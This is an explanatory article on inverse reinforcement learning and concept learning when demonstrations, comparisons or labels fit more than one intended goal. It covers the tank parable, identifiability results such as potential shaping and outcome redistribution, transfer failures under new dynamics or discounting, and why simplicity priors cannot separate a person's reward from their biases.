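# Learning an intended reward or concept when the examples fit more than one

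## Why examples can fit more than one goal

People often teach a machine a goal or a category by example, because the rule they have in mind is hard to write down. For example, a person might drive a route while a computer records the steering, or sort photographs into two piles. A learning system then searches for a rule that fits the examples. Usually several rules fit, but the person meant only one. Computer scientists call learning a goal this way *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function (a numerical statement of the goal) from observed behaviour. They usually call learning a category this way *concept learning*.

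The field's favourite illustration is a story about tanks. In the version that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, US Army researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 photographs of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each set until it answers "yes" to every tank and "no" to every empty forest. They then test it on the other half, which it has never processed, and it gets all of those right too. But the Pentagon runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so "contains a tank" and "dark picture" both fit every label, and the network had learned "dark picture".

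This story is a parable with no known primary source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the versions in print and online, concludes that the events probably never happened. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud. One teller blames the angle of the morning shadows, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. The essay traces the story's likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had put their training set together in a way that avoided the problem. Minsky also told a similar story at first hand, about a friend's machine that separated Bach chorales from students' chorales. He looked through the scores and found that the note values in a bottom corner of the page were enough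 to tell them apart.

The point of the tank story holds whether or not it happened. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who retold it in 1992, compared it to the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests. Those questions have more than one answer, but most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. On this view, the network generalised successfully, but to a category that nobody involved had in mind.

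Demonstrations can also fit more than one goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person wants to keep the cup away from a laptop but finds it difficult to control everything at once. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, so the cup passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot has only these paths to learn from, so it can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but didn't manage to show it. When it later works alone, it keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

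A careful detour around the laptop also fits more than one goal. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that from a single such path, the robot could conclude that it should stay near the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. Their simulated version of the task has five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face. Each can count in favour, count against or not count, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding the one in which nothing counts. None of these preferences is conditional. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a scenario in which the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Demonstrations that use only open cups provide no evidence about what the robot should do with a closed one.

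### The basic terms

A *state* is the information about the present situation that affects what happens next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the future regardless of the past. For a car in city traffic, the state may need only position, heading and speed, and can leave out the inner workings of the engine. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left at the lights. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A commuter's habit of taking the ring road after four o'clock is part of a policy.

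A *reward function* gives a number to each step an agent can take, so that a better course of action has a higher total. The commuter might lose one point for each minute on the road and fifty for a speeding fine. A *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, much as a hungry person prefers a decent meal now to a slightly better one in two hours. Put together, the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $x$ is the average of

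$$R(x_0, \pi(x_0)) + \gamma R(x_1, \pi(x_1)) + \gamma^2 R(x_2, \pi(x_2)) + \dots$$

over the ways the future may go, starting at $x_0 = x$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5. An optimal policy has at least as high a value as any other policy in every state.

People supply evidence about rewards and categories in several forms. A *demonstration* is a record of someone doing the task, such as a parent tying a shoelace for a child to watch. A *comparison* is a judgement about which of two things is better, such as a patient telling an optician which of two lenses gives the clearer view. Comparisons are easy to give, but each contains at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues note. Singling out one of their 242 preferences would take at least eight comparisons, even if each one halved the remaining possibilities, and learning a single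 reward function this way often takes thousands of comparisons. A *label* is a judgement about one case, such as marking an email as spam. The *concept* is the rule behind the labels, which sorts all cases into those that belong and those that don't, as "ripe" does for a shopper choosing avocados.

A *candidate* is a reward function or concept that fits all the data seen so far. Suppose a friend turns down prawns one evening and crab the next. "Avoids shellfish" and "dislikes seafood" are both candidates. A *distinguishing case* is a situation where two candidates lead to different answers, such as offering the friend a plate of cod. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one candidate to another. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, although any number can come next under some formula.

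### Two sources of error

A learner can arrive at the wrong goal through *underdetermination* or *misspecification*, even when the examples are plentiful and were produced without mistakes.

Underdetermination means that several candidates fit the data but disagree about cases that matter. If tanks only ever appeared on cloudy days, a network that detected clouds instead of tanks would do the Army no harm. But the two rules give different answers for a photograph of a tank in the sun.

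Misspecification is an error in what the learner assumes. The learner can't infer a reward from behaviour alone, so it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward produces that person's actions. This model may be wrong. The set of rewards the learner considers may also omit the intended one. For example, the person may want the robot to keep clear of the laptop only when the cup is open, but the robot may only be able to give the laptop one fixed weight. Demonstrations with open and closed cups would then lead the robot to an intermediate weight that suits neither.

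Merker and colleagues write the laptop problem down in a form that makes both errors visible. Each feature $i$ of a path $\tau$ has a value $\phi_i(\tau)$, for instance how near the cup came to the laptop. The person gives that feature a weight $\theta_i$ in the reward, and pays it an amount of attention $\beta_i$ while demonstrating. The probability that the person produces the path is then

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

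Weight and attention affect the predicted behaviour only through their product. A person with a weight of −2 on closeness to the laptop and a tenth of full attention will produce the same spread of paths as someone with a weight of −0.2 and full attention. When the attention $\beta_i$ is near zero, every possible weight $\theta_i$ predicts the same behaviour, so the robot would learn nothing about the weight from even a thousand more distracted demonstrations.

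The usual workaround assumes that the person attends equally to everything, with one $\beta$ for all the features. The data then favour a single answer, which is wrong in the laptop case. The robot treats the scatter around the laptop as evidence of indifference, and each further distracted demonstration makes it more confident. This is misspecification, and it seems the worse of the two errors because the robot's own uncertainty gives no warning. If several candidates remained, the robot could in principle notice that they disagree and ask, but here it is already confident that the laptop doesn't matter.

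The example also shows why the errors are hard to fix separately. Letting attention vary from feature to feature makes the behavioural model more realistic, but it also brings back the candidates that the cruder model had excluded. A learner that assumes more about people can exclude more candidates, even all but one, but it risks excluding the right one.

More data of the same kind fixes neither error, though it does fix an ordinary shortage of examples, which is probably why people try it first. The researchers in the tank story were reassured when they tested the network on 100 spare photographs, but these shared the weather of the training set, so they needed a different kind of photograph. For the robot, a demonstration given with the laptop in mind would help, as would some account of how people behave when they have too much to think about.

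### Why infer a reward at all

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Russell first posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell had already observed that the problem is ill-posed, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward. Economists also infer preferences from choices, which they call revealed preference. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), current work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of them.

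Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms and called the ambiguity "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is equally good under it. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added preferences for rewards that put the observed action as far as possible ahead of the next best, and for rewards that are small and mostly zero. These heuristics are sensible, but they are an explicit inductive bias that nothing in the demonstrations supports.

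A learner could instead skip the reward and copy what the person did, which is called behaviour cloning. Gammelli and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. From an expert's example routes, a cloning system learns to turn right at a particular junction, and it may fail at a junction that the expert never visited. A system that infers what the expert values, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, can choose a sensible route through streets that appear in none of the examples. The inferred reward can also guide a robot whose dynamics differ from the expert's, whereas the expert's actions may not suit that robot.

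Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) argues that rewards transfer better because small changes to the environment affect a reward less than a policy. Rewards are also hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to state exactly how to weigh each consideration against the others.

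*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that systems trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods they were compared with could not. It also describes a persistent weakness of cloning. Training covers only the states in the demonstrations, so a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can put the robot in a situation that no one demonstrated. When a system fails, the survey recommends looking for causes such as poor data coverage before blaming imitation itself.

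Reward learning has a comfortable case as well, in which underdetermination does no damage. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ collects on average. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and $w$ has length at most 1, then

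$$|w \cdot \mu(\hat\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi^*)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\hat\pi) - \mu(\pi^*)\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. This holds for every such $w$, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert without ever finding out which reward was the true one. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this idea. It requires that the features include everything the expert cares about, and the guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the totals.

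The guarantee no longer holds when the learned reward is used in a new environment, because candidate rewards that lead to the same route through one city can lead to different routes through another. This is a problem because transfer was the main reason for learning a reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh study this problem directly. In their setting, an agent acts for a person in one task after another, receives a new demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person, and tries to keep the number of surprises low.

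Someone learning an intended goal can first work out what perfect demonstrations could reveal, then choose a model of how the demonstrator acts. For categories, they can ask which rules still fit when every label is correct, which rule the learner prefers, and whether the teacher chose the examples in order to teach. They can then collect evidence that separates the remaining candidates, act sensibly while several still fit, and test which goal or concept the learner acquired.

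## Working out what perfect demonstrations could reveal

Suppose a learner has unlimited demonstrations and a correct behavioural model, so it knows exactly how the person's reward produces their actions. No real learner has these advantages, but assuming them rules out misspecification and a shortage of examples, so any remaining doubt about the reward must come from underdetermination. What this learner could find out is also an upper limit on what a real learner could find out from the same kind of data.

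Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out this limit by sorting rewards into groups. They write $f$ for the process that turns a reward into data, and put two rewards in the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Unlimited data will lead the learner to the right group but can't take it any further, because all the rewards in the group predict the same data. They then ask what the reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the learner will compute from the reward, such as the best route across a city. The differences within a group are harmless if

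$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

If this condition fails, some group contains two rewards with different best routes, and the learner can never work out which route to take, even with more data of the same kind.

A scale that rounds weights down to the nearest 100 grams groups parcels in the same way. A post office that changes its price at each full kilogram can use this scale without making a mistake, but a goldsmith can't, because differences of less than 100 grams affect the price of gold.

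### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Two rewards can produce the same behaviour even though they give different numbers to the same steps. The best-known way to build such a pair is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. Then change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

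$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ as it enters $s'$ and gives back $\Phi(s')$ as it leaves on the next step. The next step counts for only $\gamma$ times as much, so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole course of action that starts in $s_0$, everything cancels except the first potential:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

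Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Similarly, a refundable hotel deposit gives guests no reason to prefer one hotel to another if the hotel pays interest that exactly compensates them for waiting to get their money back.

*Outcome redistribution* relies on the fact that an action can have several possible outcomes. Write $\tau(s,a)$ for the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. These transition probabilities are the environment's *dynamics*. Two rewards differ by outcome redistribution if, for every state and action,

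$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')\big].$$

The change moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays £1 for heads is worth the same on average as one that pays £1 for tails. Skalse and colleagues, who defined it, call the change $S'$-redistribution. $S'$-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for something that never happens, such as a robot passing through a wall.

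Potential shaping depends only on the discount factor, and outcome redistribution depends only on the dynamics. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

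### What demonstrations determine

How much a demonstration reveals depends on how the person chooses. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the discounted total that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))},$$

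where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes it about 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 5$ about 99% of the time.

A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises the reward plus a bonus at each step for being unpredictable. Skalse and Abate justify the bonus with the example of a train journey. A route with several connections is slightly faster than the direct train if the traveller catches every connection, but slower if they miss one. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly take the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that don't depend on getting every step right.

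Both kinds of noisy behaviour determine the reward up to potential shaping and outcome redistribution. In the Boltzmann-rational case, this is because the frequencies of the person's choices reveal differences in value:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \beta\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big].$$

Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the differences between those values don't change. Redistribution doesn't change $Q^*$. Scaling can be detected from a person's choices if $\beta$ is known, because the person chooses more consistently when the rewards are larger.

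Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Start from a reward $R$ and choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state. A new reward $R'$ keeps the same actions optimal if

$$\psi(s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\gamma\psi(s') + R'(s,a,s')\big]$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R$. The other actions can fall short by any amount. A diner who always orders the soup gives no clue whether the salad comes a close second or last. A diner who orders the soup on 70 evenings, the salad on 29 and the liver on one has given away the whole order and a good idea of the gaps.

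Even this result for optimal behaviour assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. If several actions tie for best and the person only ever takes one of them, an action that never appears may be just as good as the one that does. A reward of zero everywhere then fits the demonstrations again. An optimal demonstrator may also never visit large parts of the environment, so the demonstrations contain little information about what they would do there. Noisy demonstrations are better evidence if the learner knows exactly how the errors arise, because a noisy demonstrator eventually tries every action and visits every reachable state.

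*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces part of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who studied people's choices over time. They proved in 2002 that two utilities that lead to the same choice probabilities, with the same dynamics and discount, differ only by a potential that depends on the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later analysed the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces, and adds that the reward can also vary freely in cases that the demonstrator never encounters. These results concern rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and his co-authors added the case where the reward can also depend on where the action leads, which makes outcome redistribution possible.

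### What comparisons determine

A person can also compare two paths through the environment. Let $G(\zeta)$ be the discounted total reward of path $\zeta$, and suppose the person prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1)]}}.$$

If they compare paths of every length, including the empty path, they will at some point compare a single step with nothing at all. The empty path has a total of 0, so if they prefer the step with probability $p$, its reward is

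$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers the step 73% of the time gives it a reward of about 1. This way, the learner can work out the exact reward of every possible step, which is more than it can learn from any demonstration in the same environment. If the person compares only complete paths from the usual starting states, the learner again can't detect some shaping. A potential that is the same at every starting state changes all the totals equally, so it doesn't affect the comparisons.

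Here too, a perfectly consistent person reveals less. Suppose someone always prefers a gold medal to a silver one, and silver to bronze. The learner can't tell whether that person would rather have a guaranteed silver or a coin toss between gold and bronze. When outcomes depend on chance, the learner may therefore be unable to tell even which policy is best.

Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. The learner has to ask the person the same question many times to estimate each probability. This seems hard to do with human judges, who would probably remember their last answer.

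| Data | What can change in the reward without changing the data | What the learner knows about policies in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and outcome redistribution | The full ranking |
| Noisy comparisons of paths of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | The full ranking |
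| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps | The full ranking |
| Noiseless comparisons of paths of any length | At least positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Sometimes not even the best policy |

Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows. For example, redistribution doesn't change the values $Q^*$ but can change the exact totals of complete paths, while some shaping changes $Q^*$ but not those totals. A learner with both a table of $Q^*$ and the totals therefore has fewer candidate rewards than with either alone. Unfortunately, most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

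### Using the reward in the same environment

For noisy demonstrators, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Shaping and redistribution both preserve the ranking of policies, so the learner can safely pick any reward in the group.

The full ranking of policies is useful because training often ends before reaching the best one. A learner that has observed only optimal behaviour knows which policies are best, but it may rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action determines the full ranking.

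This result is stronger than Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matched features, since it doesn't require anyone to list what the person cares about. But it requires the right behavioural model, and the usual models assume that people discount rewards by the same factor at every step. Experiments suggest that people instead discount *hyperbolically*, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't determine even the best policy. The stronger result may therefore not apply to people, however many demonstrations they give.

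### Using the reward under different dynamics

The guarantee disappears when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent can take action $a$, which leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with probability 0.5 each, or action $b$, which always pays 0.4. One candidate gives the outcomes of $a$ rewards of 1 and 0. Another gives them rewards of −9 and 10. Both pairs average 0.5:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5, \qquad 0.5 \times (-9) + 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5.$$

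Under both candidate rewards, $a$ scores 0.1 higher than $b$. A Boltzmann-rational person would choose $a$ at the same rate under either one, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two rewards.

Now suppose the probability of outcome 1 rises to 0.6. The averages become

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad 0.6 \times (-9) + 0.4 \times 10 = -1.4.$$

Action $a$ is still best under the rewards 1 and 0, but $b$ is now best under −9 and 10. If the person's reward was −9 and 10 and the learner settled on 1 and 0, it would keep choosing $a$ and lose 1.8 each time.

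Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, a rival reward can have any average in the new environment. The proof requires solving two equations. If $x$ and $y$ are the rewards for the two outcomes of $a$, the old average requires $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$, and a chosen new average $L$ requires $0.6x + 0.4y = L$. These equations always have a solution because two different sets of probabilities can't be multiples of each other. For a new average of 100, the rewards would be 498 and −497.

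The same reasoning applies to anything the learner could compute from $Q^*$, since redistribution never changes $Q^*$. Skalse and Abate draw the general conclusion in their Theorems 52 and 53. If outcome redistribution doesn't change the data, and the dynamics change in even one state, the learned reward may have the wrong best policy. The error can also be as large as their measure allows. Their distance between rewards runs from 0 to 1, and every group contains rewards that are 1 apart or arbitrarily close to it. Rewards that are 1 apart rank policies in opposite orders.

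Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives -1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards in the other directions, going right is best under both rewards on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves exactly as it intends, going right is still best under the first reward, but going left is best under the second.

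This matters for robots because engineers often train them in simulation, where the physics never quite match those of the real world. A reward learned from perfect behaviour in the simulator is not guaranteed to produce the intended behaviour in the real robot.

### Using the reward with a different discount factor

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem through potential shaping. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or pass through a middle state, receiving 0 and then 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, which is more than 1.

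Give the middle state a potential of −10 and the other states a potential of 0. The reward for entering the middle state becomes $0 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -9$, and the reward for leaving it becomes $1.2 - (-10) = 11.2$. The immediate payment of 1 doesn't change. Waiting is still worth 1.08:

$$-9 + 0.9 \times 11.2 = 1.08.$$

But suppose the learner plans with a discount factor of 0.85. Under the original reward, waiting is worth $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, still slightly more than 1. Under the shaped reward it is worth

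$$-9 + 0.85 \times 11.2 = 0.52,$$

so the agent takes 1 now. In terms of the hotel deposit, the hotel pays interest at a rate that suited the old guest, but the new guest is less patient. The deposit is now a real cost, and a large enough deposit could outweigh everything else about the hotel.

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorems 54 and 55 that any change in the discount factor, however small, can again lead to the maximum error. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in practice, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given policy.

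### How contrived the rivals are

A natural objection is that nobody would want these rewards. The theorems describe the worst case, and a learner with a reasonable inductive bias might never infer a reward of −9 followed by 11.2.

The rival rewards needn't be so extreme. In the example with two outcomes, any pair $0.5 - x$ and $0.5 + x$ averages 0.5 at even odds. When the probability of outcome 1 rises to 0.6, the average becomes $0.5 - 0.2x$. This is below the reward of 0.4 for $b$ when $x$ exceeds 0.5, so rewards of −0.1 and 1.1 are enough to change the best action. In the example about waiting, a potential of −0.5 is enough, with rewards of −0.45 and then 1.7. Waiting would still be worth 1.08 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.995 at 0.85. Even −9 and 10 could be someone's true reward, as in an ordinary bet where a gambler loses £9 or wins £10.

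The objection is stronger for very small changes. If the probability of outcome 1 rises only to 0.501, $x$ must exceed 50 before the best action changes, which means rewards of about −50 and 50 in a choice decided by a difference of 0.1. The theorems' claim that the slightest change can produce the largest possible error depends on rewards that are very large compared with the differences between policies. A learner could rule out such rewards if it knew roughly how large the person's rewards were and the best action was clearly better than the others.

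The main theorems assume nothing about inductive bias, so they allow the learner to return any reward in the right group. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate prove that giving the learner a fixed rule for choosing one reward from each group can't make a harmful ambiguity harmless. The rule gives the same answer whichever reward in the group is the true one, so if two of those rewards require different policies, the answer must be wrong for at least one of them. A rule that always picked a reward from the middle of the group could at best halve the largest error, from 1 to 0.5, which they still consider very large.

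This argument is correct, but it counts every reward in the group as something a person might want. Assumptions about the person don't help on their own, because every true reward has a troublesome rival in its group, and a learner using an unsuitable rule may pick it. Requiring the true reward and the learner's answer to belong to the same limited set can help, because the rivals may then fall outside it.

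For example, the learner could consider only rewards that ignore the outcome of an action. Outcome redistribution is then impossible, and a single reward of 0.5 for action $a$ replaces both pairs of rewards in the first example. But suppose a pedestrian takes an icy path and cares a great deal about not slipping. A single reward for taking the path would stay the same when the ice got worse. The learner could assign a penalty to the state of having fallen, but then shaping makes the reward ambiguous instead.

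To see how, let the two outcomes of $a$ be states, and give state 1 a potential of −10 and state 2 a potential of 10. At even odds the average potential is 0, so the reward for $a$ doesn't change. The shaping adds 10 to every action in state 1 and subtracts 10 from every action in state 2, if the states after them have a potential of 0. These changes also cancel at even odds, so the behaviour is the same as before. But if the probability of state 1 rises to 0.6, the value of $a$ increases by

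$$0.9 \times (0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10) = 1.8,$$

although the person's preferences haven't changed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern for noisy behaviour: demonstrations from one environment support transfer only to environments whose dynamics are similar in the right respects, though demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

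Restrictions that remove shaping tend to be severe. Skalse and Abate give the example of allowing rewards for only one kind of step. This might suit a robot that only has to press one button, but not one that must weigh the angle of a cup against its distance from a laptop. Any such restriction also brings back the risk of misspecification.

Many algorithms make a choice of this kind without presenting it as an assumption about people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method whose measure of fit is the same for every shaped version of a reward, and a built-in normalisation selects one. This makes the answer unique but, as with Ng and Russell's heuristics, nothing in the demonstrations supports the choice.

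Skalse and Abate suggest that if people's rewards are usually simple, a learner could get close to the true reward by choosing a simple one that fits the demonstrations. This would probably work as long as the simple rewards in each group resemble one another, and the result would be accurate enough for many practical purposes. But demonstrations from a single environment can't confirm that the person's reward is simple, because complicated rewards in the same group predict the same behaviour.

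## Choosing a model of how the person acts

The results about perfect demonstrations assume a correct behavioural model. Real people forget things, misjudge risks and plan only a few steps ahead, and nobody can fully describe these limitations, so any behavioural model the learner picks will be at least slightly wrong. To avoid this error, the learner could try to infer both the reward and the behavioural model from the data, without assuming anything about the person.

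### Assuming nothing about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that favoring the simplest explanation of an irrational person's behavior isn't enough to identify their preferences. They split a person's policy into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward fit an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

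Even if the learner already knows the person's policy $\pi$, which specifies what they would do in every situation, every possible reward still fits. A planner is a model of how the person turns a reward into a policy. For any reward $R$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so $R$ is consistent with everything the person does. For example, someone who eats an apple every day may like apples, or may hate them and be very bad at avoiding them.

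Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping and outcome redistribution, this one remains no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from, because a planner that ignores the reward fits the person's behaviour in all of them. The agent may also lose a lot of value by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. This loss is called *regret*. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whichever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum possible regret. The learner can't rule out that reward, since every reward fits the behaviour.

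### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A learner could choose among the planners and rewards that fit its data by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do with theories. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest, as measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

| Planner | Reward | What the person would be like |
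|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state, 0 for the others | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state, 0 for the others | Wants to do anything else, and always fails |

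Reversing both the true planner and the true reward gives another pair that fits the person's behavior. For example, the moves of an average chess player who wants to win also fit a player who wants to lose but keeps playing reasonable moves by mistake.

These pairs are so simple because a few extra lines can turn the shortest program for the true planner and reward into a program for one of them. The extra lines run the planner on the reward, then output a planner that ignores its reward and always returns the resulting policy, along with a reward of zero. The new program still contains the true planner and reward, but uses them only as intermediate steps. If the extra lines take $c$ bits, the shortest program for the absurd pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the one for the true pair.

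The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the relabelling to be short, but they leave the length limit to intuition. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem.

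An explanation that is almost as simple as another can still be much less likely. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so one that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. If the true pair were the simplest, a learner might therefore still favour it strongly over the absurd ones. The conclusion that a learner would pick an absurd pair also requires the true pair to be much more complicated than the policy on its own, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

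The evidence for the conjecture comes from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner would have to include the exact size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle involving gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Knowing everything a person would ever do would not be enough to settle such questions. This makes the conjecture plausible, though nobody has proved it.

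The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. Reversing a planner and a reward takes only a few bits in either direction, so which of the two pairs is shorter may depend on details of the language, which are a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to win at chess.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, doesn't help, because each absurd pair has one trivially simple part. A rule that both parts must be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but probably not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

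Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes that person is making.

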